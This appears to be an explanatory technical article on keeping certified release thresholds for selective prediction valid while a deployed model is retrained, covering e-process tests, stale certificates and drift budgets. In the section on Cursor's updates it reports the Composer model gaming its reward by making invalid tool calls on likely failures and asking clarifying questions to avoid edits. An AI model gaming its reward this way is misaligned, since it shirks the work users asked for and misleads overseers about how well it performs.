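# Keeping a certified release threshold valid while the model is still being trained

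## What a certified release threshold promises

In selective prediction, an operator scores the model's confidence in each answer and releases only the answers whose scores meet a cut-off, called the release threshold. Unlike a threshold picked by eye, a certified threshold comes with a statistical guarantee that the error rate among released answers is no higher than a limit the operator has accepted, except with a small probability fixed in advance. Several statistical methods can provide this guarantee for a model that doesn't change. The guarantee is harder to keep when the operator continues training the model during deployment, because the evidence for it comes from answers the model has already given, and further training changes how the model answers.

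### The release gate

In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) use the example of a regional hospital that runs a clinical question-answering model on its own machines. The hospital fine-tuned the model on its own case library and updates it every week. A rule-based program checks the dosages, contraindications and guideline citations in each answer, and a contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail that check. The hospital is not allowed to pool its data with other hospitals. It also cannot rely on a good quarterly average, because an early cluster of failures already breaches the contract.

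At each round t, the model answers a question and the answer receives a score S_t, where a lower score means more confidence. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) lists the entropy of the model's predictions, the likelihood of the generated text, and self-consistency (agreement among repeated attempts at the same question) as the usual basis for scores. Khosravi and Huo use self-consistency. They sample several answers, take the majority answer, and score it by the share of samples that disagree with it.

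The release gate at threshold q releases an answer (A_t(q) = 1) if S_t ≤ q and withholds it (A_t(q) = 0) otherwise. The verifier, which in the hospital is the rule-based program, returns V_t = 1 for a pass and V_t = 0 for a failure. The selective risk at q is the probability that a released answer fails, P(V_t = 0 | S_t ≤ q). The operator chooses the risk limit α, which is the highest selective risk it will accept, and the error probability δ, which is the chance it will accept that the certification procedure ever certifies a threshold wrongly.

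Selective risk is the failure rate among released answers, while marginal risk is the failure rate over all answers, released or not. Suppose the model answers 1,000 questions and 250 of the answers would fail the verifier. The gate releases 400 answers, 40 of which fail. The marginal risk is 25% and the selective risk is 10%. Neither rate determines the other, because a gate with a poor score could release mostly bad answers from a model that is good on average. A third ratio, released failures over all questions, is 4% here, and an operator can push it towards zero just by releasing very little. The hospital's contract concerns the selective risk. Coverage is the share of questions that get an answer, here 40%. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes the choice of threshold as a trade-off between selective risk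 and coverage, since a stricter gate can lower the selective risk but gives fewer people an answer.

Under this guarantee, an answer counts as correct if the verifier passes it. If the verifier checks only dosages, it will pass an answer with a correct dosage and a wrong diagnosis, and no statistical procedure based on its verdicts can correct for that.

### Training during deployment

The hospital's model learns by reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem, a program grades the attempt, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make attempts with high grades more likely. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) describes a common setup that pairs a rule-based grader such as Math-Verify, which compares a mathematical answer with a reference answer, with a policy-gradient optimiser such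 as PPO or GRPO. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that training for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used test cases from the programming site LeetCode instead of a learned reward model. Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* that the method suits fields where someone can write reliable rules, and that such rules typically return only pass or fail. A release gate also needs a pass-or-fail result, so one verifier can serve both training and certification.

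Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the number of values an operator must train to change a model's weights. The operator freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A. The model then computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the rank Khosravi and Huo used, B and A together hold 131,072 numbers, compared with nearly 16.8 million in W. Training so few numbers lets an operator retrain often. In their live experiments, Khosravi and Huo fitted an adapter after every 100 questions.

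### Certificates computed once

To get the standard certificate, the operator runs the model and the verifier on held-out questions, which the model has not trained on, and chooses a threshold based on the results. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a simple version, which computes an upper confidence bound on the error rate at each threshold and takes the largest threshold whose bound is within the limit.

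*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of threshold as a set of hypothesis tests. The operator fixes a grid of candidate thresholds and, for each one, tests the null hypothesis that its risk exceeds α. Rejecting that hypothesis certifies the threshold. For a gate, the operator counts the n held-out answers that pass it and the k among them that fail the verifier. The p-value is the probability that a failure rate of exactly α would produce k or fewer failures in n answers. Testing many thresholds raises the chance of a false rejection, and the paper offers several corrections. The Bonferroni correction tests each of m thresholds at the stricter level δ/m. Fixed-sequence testing takes the thresholds in an order chosen beforehand, for a gate naturally from strict to permissive, tests each at the full level δ, and stops at the first hypothesis it cannot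 reject. With either method, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every certified threshold has a risk of at most α, so the operator may deploy any of them.

The following example, calculated directly from the definitions and not taken from a source, shows roughly how much data certification requires. Let α = 0.20, which is looser than the hospital's 5%, and δ = 0.05, with a grid of m = 15 thresholds. Suppose one threshold has a true failure rate of 0.10, so its margin η, the distance below the limit, is also 0.10. If 100 held-out answers pass the gate and 10 of them fail, the p-value is 0.0057. That is low enough for a fixed-sequence test at 0.05 but not for Bonferroni, which requires 0.05/15 = 0.0033. With 120 answers and 12 failures, the p-value is 0.0025, which is low enough to certify the threshold under either correction.

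*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a different guarantee, that the expected loss on the next case is at most α when averaged over the draw of the calibration data as well. The procedure adds one imaginary case with the worst possible loss to the n calibration cases and picks the least cautious setting at which the average loss is still at most α. This works because the next case is equally likely to be any member of the set it forms with the n calibration cases, so its expected loss is the average over those n + 1 cases. The imaginary worst case ensures that the chosen setting keeps that average at most α.

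The argument needs a loss that only falls as the setting becomes more cautious, but the natural loss for a release gate can also rise. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a loss equal to the error indicator minus α on released answers and zero on withheld ones. As the threshold loosens, each newly admitted correct answer lowers the total by α and each newly admitted wrong one raises it by 1 − α, so the total can move in either direction. The paper gives an exact counterexample in which an earlier method, which takes the largest threshold that looks acceptable on the calibration data, exceeds its target. The proposed fix starts from a stricter threshold with a proven margin and loosens it by a limited number of steps. Learn then Test avoids this problem because it tests each threshold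 separately.

Conformal risk control requires the calibration cases and the next case to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) lists this first among the premises of the theorem. Learn then Test makes the stronger assumption that cases are drawn independently from one distribution. A case includes the model's answer and score as well as the question, so both assumptions cover the model too. Weekly retraining therefore breaks them even if patients and clinicians keep asking exactly the same questions.

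### Evidence gathered round by round

Ordinary p-values are unsuitable for continued testing on the live stream because each is valid only for a single look at a sample whose size does not depend on the results. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) describes a researcher who recomputes a p-value after every few subjects and stops when it falls below 0.05. Under typical conditions, the p-value will eventually fall below 0.05 even if the null hypothesis is true.

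An e-process permits continuous looking, and it does so without exchangeability. It is the wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 and bets, round after round, against the hypothesis that threshold q is unsafe. Khosravi and Huo build it from the increment

X_t(q) = A_t(q) · ((1 − V_t) − α).

The increment is 0 if the gate at q would withhold the answer, −α if the answer passes both the gate and the verifier, and 1 − α if it passes the gate but fails the verifier. Its expected value is the probability of passing the gate times (selective risk − α), so it is zero or negative exactly when the threshold is safe. In the worked example, an answer that passes the gate contributes −0.2 nine times in ten and +0.8 one time in ten, for a mean of −0.10. Without the factor A_t(q), the test would be of marginal risk instead of selective risk.

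Before each verdict the gambler names a stake λ_t(q) between 0 and 1/(1 − α), and the verdict multiplies the wealth by 1 − λ_t(q) · X_t(q). A pass raises the wealth and a failure lowers it. The upper limit on the stake keeps the wealth from going negative. After t rounds the wealth is the product

E_t(q) = (1 − λ_1(q)X_1(q)) · (1 − λ_2(q)X_2(q)) · … · (1 − λ_t(q)X_t(q)).

*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) studies the same kind of product, which it calls a capital process. The stake must be predictable, meaning that it can depend on anything up to round t − 1 but nothing from round t. A gambler who could set the stake after seeing the verdict would win every time, so the wealth would not be evidence of anything. The operator must also hold the model and the score fixed until the verdict is in, and any update takes effect from the next round.

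Now suppose the threshold is unsafe on every round. The expected increment is then zero or positive whatever happened before, so the expected multiplier 1 − λ_t(q) · E[X_t(q) | past] is at most 1. Wealth that cannot grow on average is what probabilists call a supermartingale, and for a nonnegative supermartingale starting at 1, Ville's inequality gives

P(the wealth ever reaches 1/δ) ≤ δ.

To prove this, suppose the gambler quits when the wealth first reaches 1/δ. By the optional stopping theorem, the expected wealth at quitting is at most 1, and a nonnegative quantity with a mean of at most 1 has probability at most δ of reaching 1/δ. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives a simpler version, in which a gambler making a sequence of fair bets has at most an even chance of ever doubling their money. The guarantee is anytime-valid because it bounds the chance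 of the wealth ever reaching 1/δ, so the operator can check the wealth after every answer and act on it at once, without correcting for the number of looks.

Khosravi and Huo run one such process for each threshold on a grid of m = 15, spaced between the 2% and 98% quantiles of the score. As in the Bonferroni correction, each threshold gets δ/m, so its wealth has to reach m/δ, and the chance of a false crossing anywhere on the grid is at most δ. The division of δ becomes more elaborate once the operator splits the deployment into epochs, each with its own certificate. The verifier checks withheld answers as well as released ones. Without verdicts on withheld answers, there would be no evidence on the extra answers that a more permissive threshold would release, and the gate could not open any further.

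The operator deploys the most permissive certified threshold, or releases nothing if no threshold is certified. This rule relies on monotonicity, meaning that loosening the threshold never lowers the selective risk, so every threshold stricter than a safe one is also safe. Khosravi and Huo obtain monotonicity by recalibrating the score once on held-out data with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls. They also use calibration data to build up wealth before deployment, which shortens or eliminates the initial period when the operator releases nothing.

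### How long certification takes

Return to the worked example, with a limit of 0.20 and a true failure rate of 0.10. Because wealth is a product, its logarithm is a sum, and over many rounds the sum grows at the average rate per round. For a constant stake λ, that rate over the rounds that pass the gate is

0.9 · ln(1 + 0.2λ) + 0.1 · ln(1 − 0.8λ).

Setting the derivative to zero gives λ = 0.625. A pass then multiplies the wealth by 1.125 and a failure halves it, so about six passes make up for one failure. The growth rate is 0.9 · ln 1.125 + 0.1 · ln 0.5 ≈ 0.0367. If the true failure rate were exactly 0.20, the same stake would be a fair bet, since 0.8 · 1.125 + 0.2 · 0.5 = 1.

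With 15 thresholds and δ = 0.05, the wealth has to reach 300, and ln 300 ≈ 5.70. Dividing this by 0.0367 gives about 155 rounds that pass the gate, with a standard deviation of roughly 83 across runs. If half of all answers score at or below the threshold, that means about 310 questions. The held-out test needed about 120 answers at the same observed failure rate. The sequential test needs more because it stays valid no matter when the results are checked.

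Two details of the published procedure make it slower than this. The single-epoch algorithm of Khosravi and Huo gives each threshold δ/(2m), which raises the bar to 600 and the time to about 174 gated rounds. More importantly, an operator does not know the true failure rate and so cannot compute the best stake, which the figure of 155 rounds assumes. The algorithm instead uses an estimate, the negative of the average increment so far divided by (1 − α)², capped at 1/(2(1 − α)). In the example the estimate settles near 0.10/0.64 ≈ 0.156, a quarter of the best stake. Log-wealth then grows by only about 0.0143 per gated round, and reaching even the lower bar of 300 takes about 400 rounds.

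The number of gated rounds needed depends far more on the margin than on the bar. If the true failure rate is 0.15 instead of 0.10, the margin is halved and the best stake needs about 680 rounds to reach 300, more than four times as many. A strict limit also requires many rounds. Under the hospital's 5% cap, a threshold with a true failure rate of 2.5% would need about 710.

### What a crossing proves

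A crossing rejects the hypothesis that the threshold was unsafe on every round so far, which supports only the conclusion that it was safe on at least one of them. In their proof, Khosravi and Huo freeze the wealth process just before the first round on which the threshold is safe. The supermartingale argument and Ville's inequality apply only up to that round. Across the whole grid, then, the probability is at most δ that any threshold crosses before it has had a safe round. To conclude that a threshold is safe now, they assume that the frontier, the most permissive threshold that is safe at a given moment, never moves down while the certificate is in force.

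Without that assumption, a threshold can be certified after it has become unsafe. Suppose the wealth in the worked example has climbed to 200 at a true failure rate of 0.10, and the rate then jumps to 0.30. Four passes in a row would raise the wealth to 320, over the bar of 300, and at the new rate this has a probability of 0.7⁴, or 24%. The gate would then open at a threshold where three in ten answers fail. This would not contradict Ville's inequality, because the threshold was safe in earlier rounds. Even if the wealth crosses the bar while the threshold is still safe, the wealth accumulated by then does not constrain the failure rate on any later day.

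## How a model update makes the certificate untrue

Each weekly update to the hospital's model can move the failure rate at a threshold that the operator has already certified.

### What one update changes

Khosravi and Huo point out that a training step changes the model's answers, the scores attached to them, and the probability that an answer with a given score fails the verifier. The scores change because they come from the model being trained. Under self-consistency, any training that makes the sampled answers more alike lowers the score, whether or not the majority answer is right.

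Take the gate that released 400 of 1,000 answers, 40 of which failed. Of the 600 answers it withheld, 210 (35%) would have failed. Suppose an update leaves every majority answer unchanged but makes the samples agree more often, so that 800 answers score at or below the same threshold. If the 400 newly released answers fail at that same 35% rate, they add 140 failures. The gate then releases 800 answers with 180 failures, and the selective risk rises from 10% to 22.5%. Accuracy has not changed, so an operator who tests each update only for accuracy would approve this one.

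The rule for choosing among thresholds relies on monotonicity, which an update can also break. The operator recalibrated the score only once to ensure monotonicity, using the old model's answers, so the recalibrated score may not rank the new model's answers correctly. If it doesn't, a stricter threshold may not help.

### Why reweighting does not repair it

When the mix of cases in the calibration data no longer matches the live stream, the standard statistical correction is to weight each calibration case x by p_new(x)/p_old(x), so that a kind of question that has become twice as common counts twice as much. This works under covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the chance of failure on each input stays the same.

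Suppose 80% of released answers are to routine questions and fail 5% of the time, while 20% are to rare questions and fail 30% of the time. The overall failure rate is 10%. If the mix shifts to half and half, reweighting correctly gives 17.5%. If instead the mix stays the same and a model update raises the two failure rates to 30% and 55%, the true overall rate is 35%. But reweighting still gives 10%, because the inputs haven't changed and so every weight equals one.

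An operator could weight answers as well as questions, using the ratio of the new model's probability of giving an answer to the old model's. A rule-based verifier returns the same verdict on an answer whichever model wrote it, so in principle this corrects for the changed answers. But if the old model never gave a certain answer, there is no calibration case to weight. The operator would also have to recompute the score, which under self-consistency depends on several samples at once. Khosravi and Huo separately object that methods that reweight by an estimated density ratio give bounds that hold at any single round but not at all rounds simultaneously. The hospital's contract applies continuously, so it needs a bound that holds at all rounds.

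### How often operators update deployed models

In September 2025 Cursor, which makes a code editor, published *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, an account of training a deployed model on its users' reactions. The model, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and shows the prediction only if it is confident enough. This works much like a release gate, with the user's acceptance in place of a verifier. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and that they need 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a checkpoint (a saved version of the model's weights) and collect the data for the next training step. They write that most other providers give users a new model only every few months.

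They act so quickly because policy-gradient training estimates how to improve a model from that model's own outputs, and after each update the outputs on file come from the previous version. The same mismatch between the stored outputs and the current model undermines a certificate.

In simplified form, Tab's reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward exactly when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. With its sign reversed, this reward is the increment X_t(q) from the release test at a risk limit of 0.75. Training on the reward pushes the model towards a target acceptance rate, but it doesn't bound how far the model might fall short. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, so both coverage and selective risk changed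 substantially, in this case for the better.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the same approach for Cursor's coding model Composer in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, which the course site Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026. A new checkpoint can come as often as every five hours. They acknowledge that an updated version may be worse than the last "in unexpected ways", so they run it through a set of evaluations and deploy it only if they find no significant regression. In a live comparison for Composer 1.5, the share of edits that users kept rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, so the updates evidently helped on average. However, a check for significant regressions doesn't bound the failure rate at a release threshold, and the same account includes two updates that went wrong in a way that matters for a release gate.

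While training its Composer model, Cursor discarded examples in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those attempts then earned no penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Its editing rate fell steeply until the team noticed and changed the reward. In both cases the model improved its reward by changing which attempts counted. A selective-risk target has the same weakness, because it also counts only some of the answers.

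Frequent updates are harder to handle when a model gets few requests. If Tab's requests arrive evenly, it gets 25 to 33 million in one cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours, and certification in the worked example takes only a few hundred gated rounds, a tiny part of that. (Cursor would still have no evidence for a looser threshold, because users can't accept or reject suggestions they never see.) A hospital that gets 200 questions a week might not finish certifying one version of its model before the next one replaces it.

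### A stale certificate in numbers

In the worked example, the risk limit is 20% and the certified threshold has a true failure rate of 10%. The following figures are averages calculated from the definitions, so individual runs would vary. The operator releases 150 answers, 15 of which fail. An update then raises the failure rate at the threshold to 35%.

The selective risk is over the limit from the next answer on. The running risk, the share of failures among all answers released so far, takes longer to exceed it. After 100 more releases with 35 more failures, the total is 50 failures in 250 answers, which is exactly 20%. From then on, the running risk is over the limit too.

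The single-epoch algorithm of Khosravi and Huo does not close the gate at this point. Its pseudocode sets a flag when a threshold's wealth reaches the bar and never clears that flag, so the deployed threshold can only become more permissive. Khosravi and Huo justify this by assuming that the frontier never moves down. Elsewhere in the paper, they define the certified thresholds as those whose wealth is currently at or above the bar. Under that definition, a certificate would lapse when the wealth fell below the bar.

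A lapse of this kind comes late, because the wealth from a long safe period has to drain away first. At the fixed stake of 0.625, log-wealth grows by 0.0367 per gated round, so after 1,000 safe rounds it stands at about 36.7, while the bar of 300 corresponds to 5.7. Once the failure rate is 35%, the average change per round is

0.65 · ln 1.125 + 0.35 · ln 0.5 ≈ −0.166.

The wealth therefore stays above the bar for about 31.0/0.166 ≈ 187 bad rounds, during which about 65 failures reach users. The table gives the corresponding number of releases for other failure rates.

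| Failure rate after the update | Releases until running risk reaches 20%, after 150 safe ones | The same, after 1,000 safe ones | Releases until wealth falls below 300, after 1,000 safe ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 300 | 2,000 | 365 |
| 35% | 100 | 667 | 187 |
| 50% | 50 | 333 | 108 |

Both signals are slower when the good record is longer or the breach is smaller. An update that pushes the failure rate just over the limit could go unnoticed for thousands of releases.

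With the adaptive stake that Khosravi and Huo use, the certificate in this example would typically never lapse. The stake is proportional to the safety margin estimated from all gated rounds so far. After 1,000 safe rounds, log-wealth is about 14.3. As failures accumulate after the update, the estimated margin and the stake shrink. After 667 bad rounds, both are zero and the wealth stops changing. By then log-wealth has fallen by about 7.0, which leaves it at 7.3, still above the bar.

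Lapsing can also remove a certificate that is still true. At the fixed stake, wealth shrinks on average whenever the failure rate is above roughly 14.5%. If an update moved the rate from 10% to 18%, the threshold would still be safe, but its wealth would fall below 300 after about 1,100 rounds. Wealth measures evidence of safety, so a fall in wealth is a poor substitute for evidence of harm. Getting evidence of harm requires an alarm process that bets on failures.

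### A measured model swap

Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, measured what happens when an operator replaces a model and keeps the old calibration. Their system answers multiple-choice questions using documents stored at separate sites. It returns every option whose score is at or below a threshold, rather than a single answer. A miss is a set that leaves out the correct option, and the target miss rate was 0.10.

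The threshold was the 91st smallest of the scores that the model gave to the correct answers of 100 labelled questions. The score of the correct answer to a new question is equally likely to fall into any of the 101 gaps below, between and above those scores. Ten of the gaps lie above the 91st score, so the expected miss rate is 10/101, or 0.099.

Dubey and Huo then replaced a language model of 1.5 billion parameters with one of 0.5 billion. When they calibrated the threshold on fresh questions scored by the new model, the miss rate averaged 0.099, as the formula predicts. Calibrating it on the old model's scores instead gave a miss rate of 0.164. The questions came from the same source both times, so the difference is due to the mismatch between model and threshold.

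This experiment swapped in a model a third of the size, and a single LoRA update would probably move the scores less. The miss rate also covers all questions, so it is not a selective risk. The experiment therefore demonstrates the mechanism but does not measure how large the error would be at the hospital.

It also shows how little a small calibration set can certify. The 0.099 is an average over many possible sets of 100 questions. An upper bound on the miss rate that holds for the particular set drawn, with an error probability of 0.0125, is 0.175. The stale miss rate of 0.164 is below that bound, so an alarm that tests whether misses exceed the certified bound should not fire, even though the miss rate is well above target. Dubey and Huo say their monitor is silent in this range by design. In a separate experiment with 1,000 calibration questions, the bound started at 0.121.

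### Why a long-run average does not fill the gap

Some methods give up on certifying a fixed threshold and adjust it continually. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, tightens the threshold after an error and loosens it slightly after a success. They designed it for prediction sets, but the idea is easy to write down for a release gate. Let a dial θ run from 0, where the gate releases nothing, to 1, where it releases everything. Let err_t be 1 if the gate releases a failing answer at round t and 0 otherwise. The update, with θ capped at 1, is

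θ_{t+1} = θ_t − γ · (err_t − α).

With α = 0.20 and a step size γ of 0.01, a released failure turns the dial down by 0.008 and any other round turns it up by 0.002.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates and needs no assumption about the model or the questions. Over T rounds, the sum of err_t − α is at most (θ_1 − θ_{T+1})/γ. The dial can't go below −γ(1 − α), because at or below zero the gate releases nothing, no error can occur and the dial turns back up. So the average of err_t is at most

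α + (θ_1 + γ(1 − α)) / (γT).

If the dial starts at 0.5, the allowed excess over α after T rounds is 50.8/T, which is about 5 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and half a point after 10,000.

This holds however often the operator retrains, but it covers only the average. A bad week after several good months may barely change that average, even though it would breach the hospital's contract. The dial also adjusts slowly. If the gate is releasing everything and an update raises the failure rate to 35%, the dial moves down by only 0.0015 per round on average, so it takes more than 300 rounds to move halfway down.

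The bound also has a mismatched denominator, because it covers released failures as a share of all rounds rather than of released answers. If a gate releases half of the answers and 40% of those fail, its average error is exactly 0.20, so it meets the target with a selective risk of 40%. Updating the dial only on released answers would correct the denominator, but the guarantee would still apply to an average.

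Khosravi and Huo compared adaptive conformal inference with other methods on live streams while refitting adapters. It stayed within the risk limit in all 20 replications for only one of the four pairs of model and benchmark. When they put questions in deliberately adverse orders, without retraining, it exceeded the limit in 135 of 160 streams. Both counts measure the method against a stricter guarantee than the one it provides, so they don't contradict its theorem. They do suggest that an operator with a contract like the hospital's can't treat the two guarantees as interchangeable.

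Dubey and Huo also mention that the method's output doesn't show that a harmful shift has occurred, because the method readjusts its threshold throughout the shift. An operator who wants to know whether an update did damage has to test for it separately.

### The order of operations

Training during deployment makes a certificate unreliable as a statement about the future, but it need not invalidate the test behind it. What keeps the test valid is the order in which the operator does things:

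1. Before question t arrives, fix the model, the score, the threshold and the stake, using anything observed up to round t − 1.
2. Let the model answer question t, compute the score, and release or withhold the answer.
3. Obtain the verdict and update the wealth of each threshold.
4. Only then update the model or refit the score, for use from round t + 1.

This is enough because the supermartingale argument uses only the expected increment at each round, under the model in use at that round. Even if an operator changed the model every round, a threshold that is unsafe at every round would still have at most a δ probability of ever reaching a wealth of 1/δ.

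The rule restricts only the timing of the operator's decisions, so past failures, the current wealth and the cost of computing can all influence the next update. The gate can also use the new question and answer to compute a score, as long as the operator fixed the scoring rule before seeing the question. Khosravi and Huo's single-epoch proof doesn't cover updates in the middle of a batch of questions, for which they refer operators to a version with epochs.

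Khosravi and Huo allow verdicts to arrive late. The operator can queue answers and run the verifier in batches, as long as the refitted score uses only answers with verdicts. Dubey and Huo prove that, for a single unchanged model whose misses are independent, delays do no harm if they are unrelated to the outcome and the operator fixes the stake before each batch of verdicts arrives. The proof fails if verdicts on bad answers take longer to arrive than verdicts on good ones, which could easily happen at a hospital where staff investigate suspected failures before recording them.

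An operator who sets a new threshold from a separate calibration set must also choose the model first, then draw fresh labelled questions, then compute the certificate and threshold, and only then deploy. This order keeps the calibration questions from influencing the choice of model, so the operator can compare any number of candidates on earlier data without a statistical penalty.

### Five moves that break validity

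Dubey and Huo list five breaches of this order. One is using the same calibration data to choose among candidate models and then to certify the winner. Suppose ten versions of a model all have a true failure rate of exactly 20%, and the operator tests each on 100 gated answers. A version passes at the 5% level if it has at most 13 failures, which happens with probability 4.7%. If the versions fail independently of one another, the best of the ten has a 38% chance of passing. Reusing the selection data also pushed the winner's miss rate above its target in Dubey and Huo's simulations. An operator who wants to choose after seeing the data can avoid this by declaring a finite list of candidates beforehand and dividing the error probability among them.

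In the model-swap experiment, the breach came from using the old model's threshold with a new model, which raised the miss rate from 0.099 to 0.164. Weekly fine-tuning does the same unless someone recalibrates the threshold or has a bound on how far the failure rate can move. A drift budget is meant to provide that bound.

Using a question or its outcome to set that question's terms is also invalid. In the worked example, a gambler who stakes 0.625 on every pass and nothing on every failure reaches a wealth of 300 after 49 passes, even if nine in ten answers fail. Dubey and Huo simulated a less blatant version, in which the monitor set the permitted miss rate after seeing the outcome. That monitor raised false alarms with probability 0.150, against a limit of 0.05. Six schedules that fixed the permitted rate before each question had false-alarm rates between 0.023 and 0.029.

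Repeated certification without a shared error budget is perhaps the easiest mistake to make, because each certificate looks sound by itself. If an operator issues 100 independent certificates, each with a 5% error probability, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Dubey and Huo simulated 100 model refreshes certified this way and found that the probability of a false alarm or a wrong certificate was 0.9918. When they divided a fixed budget among the certificates, the probability fell to 0.0490, within the total allowance of 0.10 for both kinds of error. Discarded attempts must also count against the budget, because otherwise an operator could keep drawing calibration data until a threshold passed by luck. In the example of 100 gated answers, a threshold right at the limit would take about 21 tries on average to pass.

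The last breach is to restart a wealth process at its starting value without giving the restart its own share of the error probability. Each new process has its own chance of crossing the bar by luck. If that chance were the full 5% every time, an operator who restarted after each weekly update would have a 93% chance of at least one false crossing in a year. Dubey and Huo give no measured figure for this breach, but they prove that restarts are safe if the operator divides the error probability among them in advance.

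## Setting a drift budget

A crossing shows only that a threshold was safe on at least one round, but the hospital's contract covers every round. To cover the other rounds, the operator can declare a drift budget before an epoch begins. The budget is the most that the failure rate at a threshold may change during the epoch, and the operator makes the test strict enough to allow for a change of that size.

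### The definition

Let r_t(q) be the selective risk at threshold q on round t, given everything that happened before that round. It depends on the model, the score and the mix of questions on round t. An epoch keeps within a drift budget ν if, for every threshold q on the grid and any two rounds s and t of the epoch,

|r_t(q) − r_s(q)| ≤ ν.

The drift budget ν must limit the change in failure rate between any two rounds in an epoch, because a limit on the change from one round to the next would let small changes add up. If ν is 0.03 and the failure rate at a threshold is 9% at its lowest, it can't exceed 12% at any time in the epoch, however many updates the operator makes.

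A drift budget can't be based on the model's overall accuracy, because the update that made samples agree more often would have used up 12.5 points of budget while leaving accuracy unchanged. The budget also needs to cover changes in the mix of questions, which can raise the failure rate without any update to the model.

The drift budget is an assumption, and the certification test doesn't check it. An operator has to support it separately, by measuring how far updates move the error rate or by restricting training.

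### Why every round is safe

The following proof comes directly from the definitions and not from a published source. It concerns one threshold q and one epoch.

1. The operator tests q at the stricter level α − ν. The increment becomes A_t(q) · ((1 − V_t) − (α − ν)), and the largest permitted stake becomes 1/(1 − α + ν), so that the wealth still can't go negative.
2. Call a round good if r_t(q) ≤ α − ν. Before the first good round, every expected increment is zero or positive, so the wealth can't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it reaches 1/δ before the first good round is at most δ. If the epoch has no good round, the same bound covers the whole epoch.
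3. So, except with probability δ, a crossing means that some round s, no later than the crossing, was good.
4. By the drift budget, every round t of the epoch then satisfies r_t(q) ≤ r_s(q) + ν ≤ (α − ν) + ν = α.

With m thresholds on the grid, each gets δ/m as before. The proof doesn't require the frontier to stay fixed or rise. It also doesn't require monotonicity, because each certified threshold has its own good round.

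Only increases in the failure rate after the good round can do harm. An operator could therefore replace the two-sided budget with a limit on how far the rate may rise from any earlier round to any later one, which would let the model improve by any amount.

If the failure rate rises by more than the declared budget, it can exceed the limit α by at most the difference. Suppose the operator declares a budget of 3 percentage points and the rate rises by 5. The failure rate is then at most (α − 0.03) + 0.05, which is 2 points over the limit. Without a drift budget, the same rise could put the failure rate 5 points over.

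The result bounds the probability that each released answer fails, but the observed share of failures can still exceed α by chance. With an error probability of 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the average of bounded variables, limits the excess to 3.9 percentage points after 1,000 releases and 1.2 points after 10,000. These figures assume the record is checked only once, and a bound that holds at all times at once would be somewhat wider.

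### Charging the test or the claim

The operator could instead leave the test at level α and make a weaker claim. A crossing would then show that some round had a failure rate of at most α, so every round of the epoch has a rate of at most α + ν.

The table shows how many rounds each choice requires in the worked example, with a limit of 20%, a true failure rate of 10% and a bar of 300. For a test at level a, the number of rounds is ln 300 divided by the growth rate at the best stake, which is 0.1 · ln(0.1/a) + 0.9 · ln(0.9/(1 − a)).

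| Drift budget | Charged to the test: level tested | Gated rounds needed to promise 20% | Charged to the claim: rate promised after 155 gated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 155 | 20% |
| 1 point | 19% | 186 | 21% |
| 2 points | 18% | 228 | 22% |
| 3 points | 17% | 288 | 23% |
| 5 points | 15% | 523 | 25% |
| 8 points | 12% | about 2,860 | 28% |

The time needed to certify a threshold grows roughly with the inverse square of the margin that remains after subtracting the drift budget, so small budgets add little time but larger ones quickly make certification impractical. A budget of 10 points leaves no margin, and the threshold would practically never be certified.

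These figures assume that the failure rate stays at 10% while the evidence comes in, but the budget allows it to rise during that time too. With a budget of 5 points, the rate could rise immediately to 15%, the level tested, and the wealth would stop growing. To be sure of certifying a threshold, an operator who charges the test needs a margin of more than twice the budget at the start of the epoch. One who charges the claim needs a margin of more than the budget.

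The two choices are mathematically equivalent, since a test at any level ℓ supports a promise of ℓ + ν. An operator that can adjust the promise can pick whichever combination of test level and promise suits it. The hospital's contract fixes the cap at 5%, so it has to test at 5% − ν.

Under a strict cap, a drift budget greatly increases the number of gated rounds needed. At a true failure rate of 2.5%, the hospital needs about 710 rounds to certify a 5% cap with no drift budget. With a one-point budget, it has to test at 4%, which takes about 1,700. If it gets 200 questions a week and half of them pass the gate, the wait grows from 7 weeks to 17. The total drift from all the weekly updates in those 17 weeks would also have to stay within one point, or the certificate would be invalid by the time it was issued.

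### The drift budget in Conformal Selective Acting

Khosravi and Huo build their drift budget from changes between consecutive rounds. Their stability assumption is that, for thresholds near the frontier, the failure rate rises by at most a slack ξ_t from round t to round t + 1. If the slack is always zero, the failure rate near the frontier never rises.

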